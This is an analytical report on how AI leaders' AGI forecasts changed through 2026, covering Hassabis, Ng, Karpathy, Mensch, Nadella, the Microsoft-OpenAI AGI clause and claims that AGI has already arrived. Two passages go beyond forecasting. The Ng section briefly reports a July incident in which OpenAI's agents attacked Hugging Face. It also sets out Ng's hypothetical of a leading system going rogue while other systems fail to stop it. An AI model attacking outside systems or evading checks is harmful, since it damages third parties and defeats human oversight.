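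Hassabis's test helps sort the scientific results of November 2026. The Claude-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis is not the highest kind of creativity by his standard, because Riemann supplied the conjecture in 1859. Inc. Russia also reported an 83-page paper in which the physicist Venkatesa Chandrasekaran, working with GPT-6 Astra, set out a new mathematical approach to quantum gravity. That is closer to what Hassabis is asking for, but physicists are still debating the approach, and Chandrasekaran shared the work with the model.

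### Marcus's charge of two timelines

Marcus (2026), in *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis*, accused Hassabis of having two incompatible timelines. At Stanford, Hassabis had forecast AGI for 2030, plus or minus a year. At Davos in January, a few months earlier, he had given a forecast that Marcus read as 2031 to 2036, which overlaps with the Stanford range only in 2031. Marcus sided with the Davos forecast and said that AGI would not arrive this decade, for the same reasons Hassabis had given there.

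Hassabis gave two forecasts at Davos that are hard to reconcile. Zanny Minton Beddoes, editor-in-chief of The Economist, reminded him on stage that in 2025 he had given a 50% chance of AGI by the end of the decade, and asked whether he stood by it. "I think I'm still on the same kind of timeline," he replied, according to the World Economic Forum transcript. But he told Kantrowitz at the same meeting that AGI was five to ten years away, which would mean 2031 to 2036. If half of his probability fell before the end of 2030, at most half was left for those years.

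Different wording may explain the gap between these two forecasts. Minton Beddoes asked about cognitive capabilities, while Hassabis had just added physical intelligence when he gave Kantrowitz the longer range. Robots that move like athletes could easily take several more years. But Hassabis also said in New Delhi that his definition had never changed, which weakens this explanation. And if his October forecast leaves robots out, some of the four-year shift since Davos comes from a less demanding definition of AGI.

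New evidence better explains the changes during 2026. Hassabis told Axios in May (*DeepMind CEO*) that his forecast reflected growing confidence that the industry had found the right technical path, and he pointed to agents, which were "really happening now." Earlier, at Davos, he had said that progress could accelerate if AI could improve itself without a human in the loop, which he called an open question. By May he saw "soft self-improvement", by which he meant that coding agents were making engineers much more productive.

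His successor at DeepMind, Koray Kavukcuoglu, later went further, claiming that such self-improvement was driving the recent leap in Google's models (Mathur, 2026, *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*). Kavukcuoglu was promoting his own products, and he spoke a month after the October profile. But Hassabis presumably knew of similar results sooner, and he had said such results would matter.

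Legg's forecast moved in the same direction. Inc. Russia reports that he raised his probability of AGI by 2028 from 50% to 65% after the November results. This is only weak support for Hassabis's forecast, because the two men founded the same laboratory and probably rely on much of the same information.

None of this explains why Hassabis lengthened his AGI forecast from 3–5 years to 5–10 years between January and March 2025. He gave no reason in either interview, and there was plenty of good news about AI at the time.

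Hassabis may also have chosen his words for effect. He admitted to Axios that some of his language was "a little bit provocative", and said he wanted governments and economists to prepare with more urgency. He had just told Google's developer conference that humanity was in the "foothills of the singularity", a phrase he used again at Stanford (McDowell, 2026). He was talking about his wording and didn't say he had adjusted his dates. Still, someone who wants an audience to hurry has a reason to mention the near end of a range, and listeners can't correct for this.

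Marcus is right that the two statements don't match, but a forecaster can change his mind between January and June. It is more damaging that Hassabis didn't present it as a change. In April he said he was on track with a forecast from 2010, and he didn't tell the magazine "I'm updating nearer and nearer" until October.

### When changing a forecast is a fault

Forecasters should change their probabilities when they learn something. They shouldn't be able to predict which way the next change will go. Let *p* be the probability that someone gives today to AGI by the end of 2030, and *p′* the probability they will give a year from now. If they are using their information well, then

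*p* = E[*p′*],

where E means the average over everything they might learn in the meantime, weighted by how likely they think it is.

A forecaster who says 50% but is certain of saying 70% next year should say 70% now, because whatever justifies the 70% is already known. Suppose another forecaster also says 50%, thinks good and bad news are equally likely, and would move to 70% after good news or 30% after bad news. The average of those two figures is still 50%, so this forecaster has done nothing wrong, whichever news arrives.

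A single revision, even a big one, is therefore no sign of a fault. A long series in the same direction is more suspicious, because the forecaster could probably have anticipated some of it. Hassabis's whole record doesn't fit that pattern, since he moved to a later date in 2025, but nearly all his changes in 2026 were towards an earlier one. "Nearer and nearer" is harmless as a description of those changes, but if he expects the trend to continue, he should already have given an earlier date.

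The midpoint of Hassabis's range fell from four years to two and a half in the about four months between the Stanford talk and the October profile. Roughly a fifth of that drop is due to the passing of time, since any fixed date would have come four months closer, and the rest is a revision of his forecast.

A forecaster can also err by moving back and forth. If a calibrated forecaster starts at 50% on a claim, the squares of his changes in probability should add up to 0.25 on average by the time the answer is known. Going from 50% to 20% and back adds 2 × 0.3² = 0.18 to that sum, though the forecast ends where it began. Hassabis rarely attaches probabilities to his ranges, so nobody can do this calculation for him, but the middle of his range went from early 2029 to 2033 and back in 21 months, which is a lot of movement for so little net change.

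Hassabis's beliefs most likely changed less than his wording did. He gave two incompatible summaries of his view at one Davos meeting, which suggests that he had a broad range of dates around 2030 in mind and described it loosely, depending on the question. The October forecast looks more like a real change, because he said he had changed his mind.

### Whether he is still a skeptic

In 2025, Hassabis was among those who expected AGI later. TIME compared his forecast of five to ten years with Altman's and Amodei's and called it "a rather pessimistic view when judged by industry standards". The Decoder compared his caution with LeCun's. But Hassabis was cautious only about when AGI would arrive and how demanding its definition should be. He never shared LeCun's main objection, that LLMs are the wrong foundation.

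By October 2026 the label no longer fitted Hassabis, because his forecast of two to three years fell within the roughly three that make someone a short-timeline leader. Kanchwala notes that Amodei had also said "two to three years" in January 2025, with a different definition. Hassabis still expects AGI later than Amodei, whose window closes in January 2028, while Hassabis's opens that October. He remains skeptical only in insisting that AGI has not arrived and that a system must be able to invent before it qualifies.

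Anyone who later grades Hassabis's forecasts will have to grade them all together, because about half will have been wrong whether AGI by his definition arrives in 2029 or in 2033. His admirers could quote his forecasts of January 2025 and October 2026 in the first case, and what he said at Davos in the second.

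## Andrew Ng and others who put AGI decades away

Andrew Ng's forecast has changed far less than Hassabis's. In 2023 he said AGI might take 30 to 50 years, and in February 2026 he still put it "many decades away." He has never given a probability or a calendar year, and none of his statements places AGI before the 2040s.

### What he said, and when it falls due

The table's last column counts "decades" as 20 years and "many decades" as 30, which are about the shortest periods those phrases could mean.

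| Date | Statement | Occasion | Earliest year due |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | "Some sort of AGI," maybe, after another 30 or 50 years of progress | Online conversation with LeCun | 2053 |
| July 2023 | 30 to 50 years, maybe longer | Talk at Stanford | 2053 |
| Probably early 2024 | "At least decades away" | Letter to newsletter readers | 2044 |
| September 2024 | Decades away; "I hope we get there in our lifetime, but I'm not sure" | Press report of an interview | 2044 |
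| November 2025 | "Still decades away or longer" | Letter to newsletter readers | 2045 |
| February 2026 | "Many decades away" | Interview with Fast Company | 2056 |
| September and October 2026 | No date for AGI | Bloomberg TV; NDTV World Summit | None |

Ng gave his longest estimate in an undated letter, *AGI Progress Report*, where he wrote that the field had made one year of exciting progress in what might be "a 50- or 100-year journey." He used almost the same words with LeCun but said 30 or 50 years, according to *Ng and LeCun on the 6-Month Pause (Transcript)*. The figure from the Stanford talk appears in Coconote's automatic transcript.

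Andrew Ng said AGI was "many decades" away in an interview that Fast Company posted on 27 February 2026, according to PYMNTS's *AI Pioneer Andrew Ng Expects Decades-Long Wait For AGI*. He said that "we are closer than before," but he was still applying what he called the original definition of AGI.

The strong models released between 2023 and early 2026 therefore barely changed his forecast. AGI would be "closer than before" even if only time had passed. If he still means 30 years, his date has moved from 2053 to 2056, though a three-year delay matters much less to a forecast that long than to one of Musk's.

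It is less certain whether the models of autumn 2026 changed Ng's mind, because his reported remarks since then have mostly been about danger and jobs. Constantin (2026) reports in *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction* that Ng accused the industry of stoking fear to win publicity and shape regulation. In October he spoke in New Delhi about the July incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and code. According to NDTV Profit (2026), he said these were "engineering problems to be solved" and compared AI to aviation, which became safe through repeated repairs. He added at the same event that AI "just doesn't work that well yet," which suggests that he hasn't cut decades from his forecast.

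### His case against a lower bar

Ng defines AGI as an AI that can do any intellectual task a human can. His examples, in Business Insider's *AI companies that say AGI is close are using dubious definitions* (2024), were learning to drive a car, learning to fly a plane and writing a doctoral thesis. He said some companies use "very non-standard definitions," and that with a low enough bar "we could get there in 1 to 2 years."

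He had explained the danger of this in *The Easiest Way to Achieve Artificial General Intelligence*, using the example of researchers who define a robot as self-aware if it recognises itself in a mirror. Such a robot isn't very hard to build, and about ten years earlier the press had announced that one had passed the test and was self-aware. The researchers had met a narrow technical condition, but readers understood "self-aware" in its ordinary sense. Ng expects the same confusion when a company announces AGI by its own definition.

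Ng thinks the confusion already does harm. In his newsletter, The Batch (2025), he described an exchange with an 18-year-old who wrote to say he worried AI would leave him no useful work by the time he graduated. Ng also says chief executives have chosen projects by assuming that AI will soon do more than is likely. If investors do the same, he fears a bubble and then another "AI winter," a period of disappointment and reduced funding.

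The complaint is fair when applied to Huang's test-score definition, and Ng has kept his own definition fairly constant since 2023. But definitions can't explain the whole disagreement, because Hassabis sets a higher bar for AGI than Ng does and still expects it much sooner. He and Ng disagree about how fast the research will progress.

Ng's argument about speed is weaker. He told NBC News in late 2025 that AI training was so complex and manual that it would not reach AGI "just by itself," according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Andrew Ng Joins Ongoing Row on AGI, Calls it ‘Limited’*. His point about manual work has held up poorly, at least in programming, since Claude was writing most of Anthropic's merged code by May 2026. This doesn't refute him, though, because deciding how to train a model is a different task from writing code.

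He also expects AGI to need breakthroughs that nobody can yet describe. Stellar Moments' *Andrew Ng* (2026), a summary of an interview at Davos, quotes him as saying that any existing technology "by itself is not a path to AGI." That is probably true, but the modern chatbot also came from combining techniques that could not have produced it alone. His claim gives no reason to expect the necessary breakthroughs in 30 years rather than five.

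His caution may come partly from having been too optimistic about self-driving cars and a robot to load dishwashers, as he admitted to LeCun. He also has a commercial interest in AGI being far off. TIME describes him as the managing general partner of AI Fund, which builds and finances AI applications, and in the November 2025 letter he complained that investors were avoiding such start-ups for fear that better models would put them out of business.

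### The Turing-AGI Test

Ng proposed a test of his own in his New Year letter, *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* (2026). He calls it the Turing-AGI Test, after Alan Turing's proposal that a machine should try to pass for a person in a text conversation. It works as follows:

1. The subject, either an AI or a skilled professional, gets a computer with internet access, a web browser and software such as Zoom.
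2. A judge designs a work assignment lasting several days and keeps it secret beforehand.
3. The subject first trains for the work, for example as a call-centre operator.
4. The subject then does the work, in this case taking calls, and receives feedback along the way.
5. The AI passes if it performs as well as a skilled human.

Keeping the test secret is the main improvement on ordinary benchmarks, because developers know the published test sets and end up tuning their models to them, at least indirectly. Ng also thinks his test is better than Turing's, because the Loebner Prize, a competition that ran Turing's test, rewarded programs for imitating human typing errors. His version measures useful work and includes learning on the job, which he considers a major weakness of current models.

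But he doesn't say how many assignments a system must pass. Suppose an AI can do nine in ten remote jobs as well as a skilled person. If the judge picks one job at random, it passes with a probability of 0.9. If it has to pass ten such jobs, the probability is

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35,

and with 30 jobs it is about 0.04. A judge who deliberately looked for weak spots would need fewer. The same system could therefore count as AGI or fail badly, depending on a number Ng left out.

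The test is also easier to meet than his definition. It takes place entirely through a computer, so an AI could pass without being able to drive or fly. If one passed in 2029, Ng would have to say either that AGI had arrived decades early or that his test didn't detect it. Saying that AGI had arrived would be the honest answer, since he offered the test as a way for companies to claim it. The test is therefore the best way to show before the 2040s that his forecast was wrong, but as of December 2026 there was no public sign that anyone had held the competition he suggested.

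### Driving, flying and writing a thesis

Of Ng's three examples, driving best shows why he says "learn to." Waymo, a sister company of Google, carries paying passengers in several American cities without a driver. But its engineers spent well over a decade building a system for that one job, and it operates in areas they have prepared for, while LeCun's teenage learner can soon drive in a town he has never seen. At Davos, Ng reportedly made the example harder by asking for an AI that could learn within minutes to drive a truck through a jungle, which no known system is close to doing.

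Automated flying also relies on specialised systems that engineers designed and certified for aircraft. Autopilots handle most of an airline flight, some airliners can land themselves in fog, and Garmin sells an emergency system that lands a small plane if the pilot collapses. A general-purpose model can explain a Cessna's controls very well, but no developer appears to have shown one that learned to fly a real plane from a course of lessons.

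The thesis is much closer. The Claude-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, if it stands, would be a greater achievement than most doctorates, and GPT-6 Astra helped Chandrasekaran write his 83-page physics paper. But people took part in both, and a doctoral student has to find a question worth several years' work, recover from failed attempts and defend the result. Mathematics also suits current models unusually well because a reader or a program can check a proof, whereas a thesis in field biology would need someone to collect data in the field.

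Writing a thesis might not be the hardest of Ng's three tasks, though it might have looked that way in 2024. In his conversation with Ng, LeCun had cited Moravec's paradox, the observation that chess and writing are easier for machines than clearing a dinner table. No single system could do all three tasks in December 2026, so by Ng's definition AGI had not arrived.

In November 2025 Ng also wrote that he wouldn't trust a leading language model on its own to prioritise his calendar, screen résumés or order his lunch. One of his teams had built a decent résumé screener, but only after a lot of customisation. His doubts about these tasks are easier to disprove than his AGI forecast, because a model that handled an unfamiliar office's calendar for a month without special engineering would show that his view was out of date.

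### Is AI good enough to destroy most jobs?

At the NDTV World Summit in October 2026, Ng said that AI is "just not good enough to destroy the vast majority of jobs," according to NDTV's *Keep Learning New Skills, Jobs Will be There*. He pointed to software engineering, the field AI has affected most, where American job postings were rising. He said this was because engineers who get more done are worth hiring in larger numbers.

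American software job postings rose nearly 15% between late February 2025, when Anthropic launched its programming tool Claude Code, and June 2026, according to figures NDTV cites from Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed. All job postings together fell 7% over the same period. But senior roles made up 71% of the increase in software postings. Jobs with AI in the title accounted for 37% of it.

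Beginners have done worse. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford reported in *No Widespread Displacement* (August 2026) that employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. The finding in the title supports Ng, but the 19% gap gives young people reason to be less reassured than he wanted. Both findings are consistent with firms using AI for work they used to give juniors and hiring experienced people to supervise it, though neither proves that AI is the cause.

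Ng's narrow claim is almost certainly right, because AI could eliminate a third of all jobs and still leave the vast majority. He went further, saying that emerging data suggested AI was creating more jobs than it destroyed. A rise in postings in one occupation can't establish that, partly because a posting isn't a hire. He had also qualified his optimism at Davos, warning that India's outsourcing workers could face significant displacement if they didn't learn new skills quickly enough.

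None of this is strong evidence of when AGI will arrive, because someone who expects it in 2029 and someone who expects it in 2060 could both have predicted that most people would still have jobs in 2026.

### Smith, Li and Karpathy

Three other people from the industry made forecasts more comparable to Ng's than to Musk's. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told reporters in Britain in November 2023 that there was no chance of AGI in the next 12 months, and that it would take years, if not many decades. The 12-month claim proved correct, but it was very safe, since none of the leaders who expected AGI soon had promised it by November 2024. The rest of his statement allows for any date from the mid-2020s to the end of the century.

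Robin Li, who runs Ng's former employer Baidu, said at the VivaTech conference in Paris in May 2024 that AGI was more than ten years away. His forecast will be wrong if AGI arrives before May 2034. If Hassabis's October forecast is right, AGI will arrive about five years before that date.

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI and former head of AI at Tesla, told the Dwarkesh Podcast in October 2025 that AGI was about a decade off. He drew on his years working on self-driving cars, where impressive demonstrations came long before a reliable product. In his experience, each further "nine" of reliability, from 90% to 99% to 99.9%, takes about as much work as the one before. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time and can't correct its mistakes finishes 100 steps without an error only 37% of the time, compared with about 90% of the time if it gets each step right 99.9% of the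 time.

Karpathy's is the only one of these forecasts that could prove wrong in either direction. It would be too pessimistic if AGI arrived in 2028 and too optimistic if AGI hadn't arrived by 2050. Ng's forecast could hardly prove too optimistic, because he allows that AGI may not come in our lifetime.

A forecast of "decades" also leaves out how likely the speaker thinks an early arrival is. PYMNTS cites a survey in which AI experts gave a 50% chance of machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, and a 10% chance by 2027. Those experts could truthfully say that such machines were probably decades away, but so could someone who put the chance by 2027 at one in a million. If AGI arrived by 2027, that person's forecast would have failed far worse than the experts'.

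In *Written Statement of Andrew Ng*, prepared for a Senate forum in December 2023, Ng broke human extinction by AI into three steps. He gave a 1 in 1,000 chance that a leading system goes rogue, 1 in 100 that the other systems fail to raise the alarm or stop it, and 1 in 100 that it gains the means to kill everyone. Multiplied together, these come to 1 in 10 million over a century. Constantin reports the result as Ng's estimate of the odds, but Ng called the calculation hypothetical and some of its assumptions debatable. Even so, the breakdown lets critics dispute a particular step and propose a different number. Ng doesn't appear to have published anything similar for the arrival of AGI.

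## Arthur Mensch and Satya Nadella: AGI is the wrong thing to measure

Unlike Ng, who forecast "many decades", Arthur Mensch of Mistral AI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft have given no date for AGI, because they think AGI is the wrong way to measure progress. Mensch prefers to measure how long an AI agent can reliably work on a real task. Nadella said in February 2025 that he would look for economic growth of about 10% a year. Anyone can check either measure, but neither man said what result he expected or by when.

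### Mensch: from disbelief to a "north star"

In April 2024 Mensch told the New York Times, "I don't believe in AGI." He also said a "very religious" fascination was driving the industry's biggest names (Fortune, 2024). In June 2025 he called AGI "a marketing move." The last two remarks concern the motives of people who talk about AGI. They may be fair, but a company can exaggerate to please investors and still build what it promised.

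In a January 2026 interview with Kantrowitz, which Global Advisors' *Quote* reproduces in part, he called AGI "a north star" for making a system better over time. Businesses are complex, he said, and "you can't solve that with a single abstraction like AGI." He had previously not believed in AGI, and now accepted it as a direction, but still not as something that would arrive in a particular year.

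In the same interview, according to Global Advisors, he argued that no human can solve every task, so AI needs some specialisation too. But people specialise largely because they don't have time to learn every profession, whereas developers can train one model on both surgery and tax law. Mensch's argument works better for knowledge that a company keeps to itself. No model can learn from public text how a particular insurer settles disputed claims, so someone has to give it the files, the rules and permission to act. A brilliant new employee would need the same things, though, so this is no reason to think AGI is impossible or far off.

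His preferred measure needs a more precise definition before anyone can use it. If two agents fix the same fault in a program, one in 20 minutes and the other in six hours, measuring by running time gives the slower agent a score 18 times higher. METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, avoids this by using the time a person would need for the task as a proxy for its difficulty, according to Every. The measure also needs a success rate. An agent that gets a day's work right nine times in ten is useful if someone checks the results, but no company would let it run the payroll alone.

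With those additions, the measure can test Mensch's view that AI improves by degrees. A sudden jump from agents that do a day's work to agents that run whole departments would count against that view, even if nobody called it AGI. A single general model that replaced specialised systems in most companies with little adaptation would also count against it. But Mensch doesn't appear to have said how long agents would be able to work by 2026 or 2027, so it's unclear whether the rapid rise in measured lengths surprised him.

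### What Nadella meant by 10%

Nadella made the other proposal in Patel's February 2025 interview *Satya Nadella*. Patel asked what Microsoft would do if its AI revenue grew tenfold, to $130 billion a year. Nadella answered that the first thing to look for was economic growth, and that "the real benchmark" was "the world growing at 10%." He said a company "self-claiming some AGI milestone" was "nonsensical benchmark hacking," which means scoring well on a test without having the ability it is supposed to measure.

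People often quote Nadella's 10% without saying which economy he meant. The clearest reading is 10% growth for the world and 5% for developed countries. He began by saying he wanted the developed world to grow as it did in the Industrial Revolution, and mentioned 10% and 7%, then 5% for developed countries after inflation. Shortly afterwards he gave 10% for the world, without mentioning inflation. Patel took this to mean an extra $10 trillion a year in a world economy of about $100 trillion, and Nadella accepted that figure.

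He almost certainly meant the 10% to exclude inflation too, because the test would otherwise be worthless. World output in current dollars rose by more than 10% in 2021 because of higher prices and the recovery from the pandemic. Developed economies also grew by more than 5% after inflation that year, just by reopening. Either version of the test must therefore require growth that lasts several years, a condition Nadella left out.

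Nadella, who said he was not an economist, suggested that developed countries were growing at 2%, or about zero after inflation. But the usual 2% figure already excludes inflation. Economic historians generally put British growth during the early Industrial Revolution at only 1% to 2% a year, so he was asking for growth several times faster than that.

AI has not passed the test in either version. In October 2025 the International Monetary Fund put world growth, after inflation, at 3.2% for 2025 and 3.1% for 2026. Its figures were 2.0% and 2.1% for the United States, and 1.6% in both years for advanced economies as a group. These were estimates and forecasts, and final figures for 2026 don't exist yet, but world growth would have to more than triple to reach 10%, and ordinary revisions are far too small to make up the difference. The world economy would double in about seven years at 10%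 annual growth, compared with more than 23 years at 3%.

### Why growth could stay low even with AGI

Nadella gave Patel several reasons to expect a delay. Before personal computers, he said, a multinational company made its forecasts by faxing numbers around and copying them into a memo, which arrived perhaps just in time for the next quarter. Email and spreadsheets sped this up only after people changed the whole process. He expects AI to require the same slow reorganisation in sales, finance and supply chains.

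The law could take even longer to adapt. Nadella said companies can't deploy powerful AI today unless a human takes legal responsibility for it, and that no society would accept "AI did that" as an excuse. He also doubted that a democracy could stay stable if owners of capital received all the gains. All three obstacles would remain even if a laboratory built a perfect AGI tomorrow.

Some of the delay is a matter of arithmetic. Suppose half of all work happens at a computer, and AGI learns to do all of it at almost no cost. The people who did that work move to the other half, such as building, nursing and repairs, where productivity stays the same. If the economy needs both kinds of work in fixed proportions, output can at most double. Spread over 20 years, that adds

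2^(1/20) − 1 ≈ 3.5% a year.

Adding ordinary growth of 3% brings the total to about 6.6%. In this example, AGI exists and companies adopt it everywhere, but world growth is still below Nadella's 10% every year. Growth would be faster if AI also invented better robots or if companies adopted it within a decade, so the example shows only that AGI doesn't guarantee 10% growth, not that 10% is out of reach.

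High growth wouldn't prove that AGI had arrived, either. China's economy grew by roughly 10% a year for three decades without AI, largely by adopting methods that richer countries already used. Building a data centre also adds to measured output, whether or not anybody finds a good use for it. Nadella saw this problem and said that growth "can't just be supply-side."

Nadella came closest to forecasting 10% growth in a joke about Microsoft's future value, when he told Patel that the world was going to grow at 10%, "so we'll be fine." The podcast's own summary says he "does believe in 10% economic growth," which makes his test sound like a forecast. Patel's second *Satya Nadella* interview, from late 2025, is further evidence against that reading. In it, Nadella said that growth from the Industrial Revolution appeared only after about 70 years, and that AI might shorten that to 20 or 25. Counting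 from that interview, growth would appear between 2045 and 2050, so by his own account nobody should have expected AI to pass his test in 2026.

### Work that keeps changing

Patel also asked Nadella whether a machine would ever be able to do anything a person can do on a computer. Nadella objected that such work keeps changing. If an agent sorts his email, he said, he can spend his time on the three drafts that need his judgment. Patel asked whether AI would eventually handle those too. "It may," Nadella replied, but then "there will be a third thing."

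New technology has often created new jobs, which supports his view, but earlier machines couldn't learn those jobs. If a system can pick up an unfamiliar task as fast as a person can, it can learn each new job too. Patel made the same point with horses, which are still useful on some terrain but no longer work in the streets by the million. Nadella answered that people have valued this narrow sort of mental work for only about 200 years, and that powerful machines need not take away human agency. His answer may reassure people about their worth, but it leaves open whether employers would still pay them.

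In late 2025 Patel pressed Nadella harder on learning. He said a model that could learn on the job, as people do, might have copies working throughout the economy, all pooling what they learned. The company that owned it would pull far ahead of everyone else. Nadella agreed that if one model were the only one in wide use, saw all the data and kept learning, it would be "game set match." But he didn't expect a single model to win in every field, country and type of customer at once.

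Nadella's reply was about competition between companies, and he did not dispute Dwarkesh Patel's assumption about what AI could do. The market for AI coding tools gave his reply some support. His other interviewer, Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis, said that Microsoft's share of that market had fallen from nearly all of it to under a quarter in a year, as several rivals grew. But this is weak evidence about the case Dwarkesh Patel described, because a market can have many suppliers before continual learning arrives and only one afterwards.

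Nadella said in that interview that superintelligence would need another "five, six, seven, eight breakthroughs," and that he wanted Microsoft's own research team to be ready for them. Hassabis expects AGI, which is less advanced than superintelligence, to need only one or two. When Patel mentioned someone with "2040 timelines," Nadella talked about research budgets and neither accepted nor rejected the date, so his answer was not a forecast of 2040.

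By autumn 2026, Nadella had become more willing to use the industry's vocabulary. On 13 September, the day after Amodei called for slower development, he welcomed "deliberate pacing" and wrote that superintelligence was not worth pursuing unless it helped humanity and stayed under human control. Raj (2026) reports in *AI must help humanity or it's not worth pursuing* that he also wanted companies to build their own continuous learning systems without depending on a single provider. He had predicted in late 2025 that no one model would win everywhere, and he was now campaigning for that outcome.

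In November he went further and described himself as "AGI-pilled," slang for someone convinced that AGI is a serious prospect. Slashdot's *Satya Nadella Says He's AGI-Pilled Now* (2026), relaying The Verge, reports that he meant this "at an economy level," meaning that AI might bring startling changes to the economy and politics. This fits his 2025 argument better than the headline suggests, since he had always cared more about economic effects than test scores. He sounded more convinced that the effects would be large, but he still hadn't given a date.

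### A contract that depended on AGI

When Nadella mocked self-declared AGI in February 2025, Microsoft could have lost a great deal from such a declaration. Its contract with OpenAI contained an "AGI clause," which would end Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI achieved AGI. Willison (2026) traces the clause's public wording from 2019 in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*. The table lists the main versions.

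| Version | How to tell that AGI had arrived | What Microsoft would lose |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | OpenAI's charter, the only public definition | Commercial rights to later technology |
| 2023, as reported in December 2024 | Systems able to earn early investors their maximum profit, about $100 billion in total | Commercial rights to later technology |
| October 2025 | OpenAI declares it and an independent expert panel agrees | Exclusive rights, its share of OpenAI's revenue, and access to research methods |
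| April 2026 | The clause no longer applies | Nothing |

The 2023 version measured AGI by money, as Nadella later proposed, but its threshold was far lower. A total profit of $100 billion is about a thousandth of one year's world output. OpenAI could have reached that sum with a very popular product that fell well short of human ability and hardly changed the world's growth rate.

The October 2025 agreement removed much of the danger for Microsoft because the company kept the right to use OpenAI's models and products through 2032, including those built after AGI, according to Microsoft (2025). In February 2026 the two companies said the contract's definition of AGI had not changed, but two months later they dropped the clause. Microsoft (2026) announced that OpenAI would keep paying it a share of revenue, up to a cap, through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress." In return,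 Microsoft gave up its exclusive licence.

The Irish Times' *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen ties in revised AI deal* (2026) quotes a person familiar with Microsoft's position who was glad to be rid of "the fear of them triggering the AGI clause." It puts OpenAI's payments to Microsoft at 20% of OpenAI's sales. Prior (2026), in *Microsoft (NASDAQ: MSFT) Books $24.1 Billion From OpenAI*, found in Microsoft's annual filing that its total revenue from dealings with OpenAI, including those payments, was $24.1 billion in the year to June 2026. An AGI declaration would not have ended all of that revenue, but Nadella had enough at stake to have good reason to say that OpenAI shouldn't be the one to judge whether it had reached AGI.

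Microsoft also had a reason to encourage excitement about OpenAI, because it owned about 27% of the company, a stake worth roughly $135 billion in October 2025. It gained if investors thought OpenAI was close to AGI, but until the clause disappeared in April 2026, it could lose if OpenAI said it had reached AGI. Nadella called himself AGI-pilled nearly seven months later. That timing is suspicious, but Hassabis, who had no such clause to worry about, brought his forecast forward the same autumn, so new models may explain both changes.

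Mensch's interests are simpler. The profile *Arthur Mensch* reports that Mistral raised €3 billion in September 2026 at a valuation of more than €21 billion. OpenAI had been worth about 35 times as much that April. If the company that spends most on training builds AGI and takes the market, Mistral will probably lose. It has a much better chance if businesses want systems they can adapt and control, which is what Mensch says they need. His favourite measure also suits his products, since Mistral AI (2026) advertised a model in May 2026 as "built to run for long stretches." These interests don't make him wrong, and Altman and Amodei raise far more money by arguing the opposite.

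### What a dismissal can earn

Nadella deserves some credit for spotting a real problem early. Nineteen months after he complained about self-claimed milestones, Huang and Brockman announced, without giving a definition or a test, that AGI had arrived. Nadella judged well how the industry would behave, but he wasn't predicting what AI would be able to do.

Neither Nadella nor Mensch can claim credit for each year that passes without AGI because, as with Ng's "decades," nobody knows how likely they thought an early arrival was. Someone who says "I don't believe in AGI" might think it almost impossible, or might expect astonishing machines and dislike the word. For the same reason, critics couldn't fairly count Mensch's remark as a failed forecast if AGI arrived next year, though it would look foolish.

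Nadella put dates only on predictions about business. He told Patel in February 2025 that companies would build too many data centres, that prices would fall, and that he was "thrilled" to be leasing a lot of capacity in 2027 and 2028. These predictions bear indirectly on AGI, because machines that could do most office work would probably create enough demand to fill every data centre. By late 2025 Microsoft was renting computing power from smaller companies because it didn't have enough of its own. If capacity is still scarce and expensive at the end of 2028, Nadella will have underestimated the demand for AI.

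## Has AGI already arrived?

If AGI already exists, many of the longer forecasts were wrong, including Ng's "many decades" and Robin Li's "more than ten years." LeCun's claim that human-level AI would not come within two years of November 2024 would also be wrong, by about two months. In autumn 2026 Huang, Brockman and Musk each said that AGI, or something beyond it, was here. LeCun and Marcus disagree, and so does ARC Prize, the nonprofit whose test OpenAI used to promote its new model. Both sides mostly agree on what the models have done, so the answer depends largely on how AGI is defined.

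### From "whooshed by" to "AGI has arrived"

Altman came close to saying that AGI had arrived in late 2025. When Kantrowitz suggested to him that his descriptions of OpenAI's models seemed to fit his own definition of AGI, Altman replied that the term was underdefined, and that he wished everyone could agree that we had "whooshed by" AGI and were moving towards superintelligence. Kantrowitz gave this account while questioning Hassabis at Davos, and Marcus transcribed it. Hassabis answered "absolutely not" and said that AGI shouldn't become a marketing term. Days before Astra's release, Altman himself called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term," according to AInauten's *OpenAI hails ‘new era of artificial general intelligence’ with Astra model release*. Mensch had made much the same complaint more than a year earlier.

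Andrew Gordon Wilson, a machine-learning professor at New York University, made a more careful case in July 2026, arguing that models now beat most people at most problems that a person could solve on paper. Comparing models with most people is reasonable, since general intelligence doesn't require being the best in every field, and on that comparison he is probably right. But problems on paper come clearly stated with the necessary facts, while a plumber or a project manager spends much of the day finding out what the problem is.

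Huang has been less careful. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* counts two such declarations from him in 2026, the first citing the popularity of AI agents. Shortly before Astra appeared, he also told investors that "for many tasks, we could say that we've already achieved AGI," as TechRadar's *Jensen Huang says AGI doesn’t really matter* reports. That is an odd use of the term, because a system that reaches human level on many tasks may still not be general.

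OpenAI released Astra on 3 September. Axios' *Welcome to the AGI era* (2026) reports that Brockman told reporters people might later see the model as the arrival of AGI, and that he ended the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era." He presented this as his personal belief and left users to decide. NDTV notes that OpenAI's documents about the model did not formally declare AGI.

Huang went further a few days later, writing in a post that "AGI has arrived." He added that OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia processors and that 400,000 more were coming. He offered no other evidence, and Nvidia profits from that expansion. The Tribune's *Nvidia Chief Jensen Huang declares arrival of AGI* reproduces the post.

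### What ARC-AGI-3 tests

Brockman and Huang didn't name a test, but much of the argument that followed was about ARC-AGI-3, a collection of small turn-based games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human. The games therefore come without instructions. A player has to try things to discover what they do, work out what counts as winning, and plan how to win. In one game, set in a maze, the player has to learn how guards and moving patrols behave.

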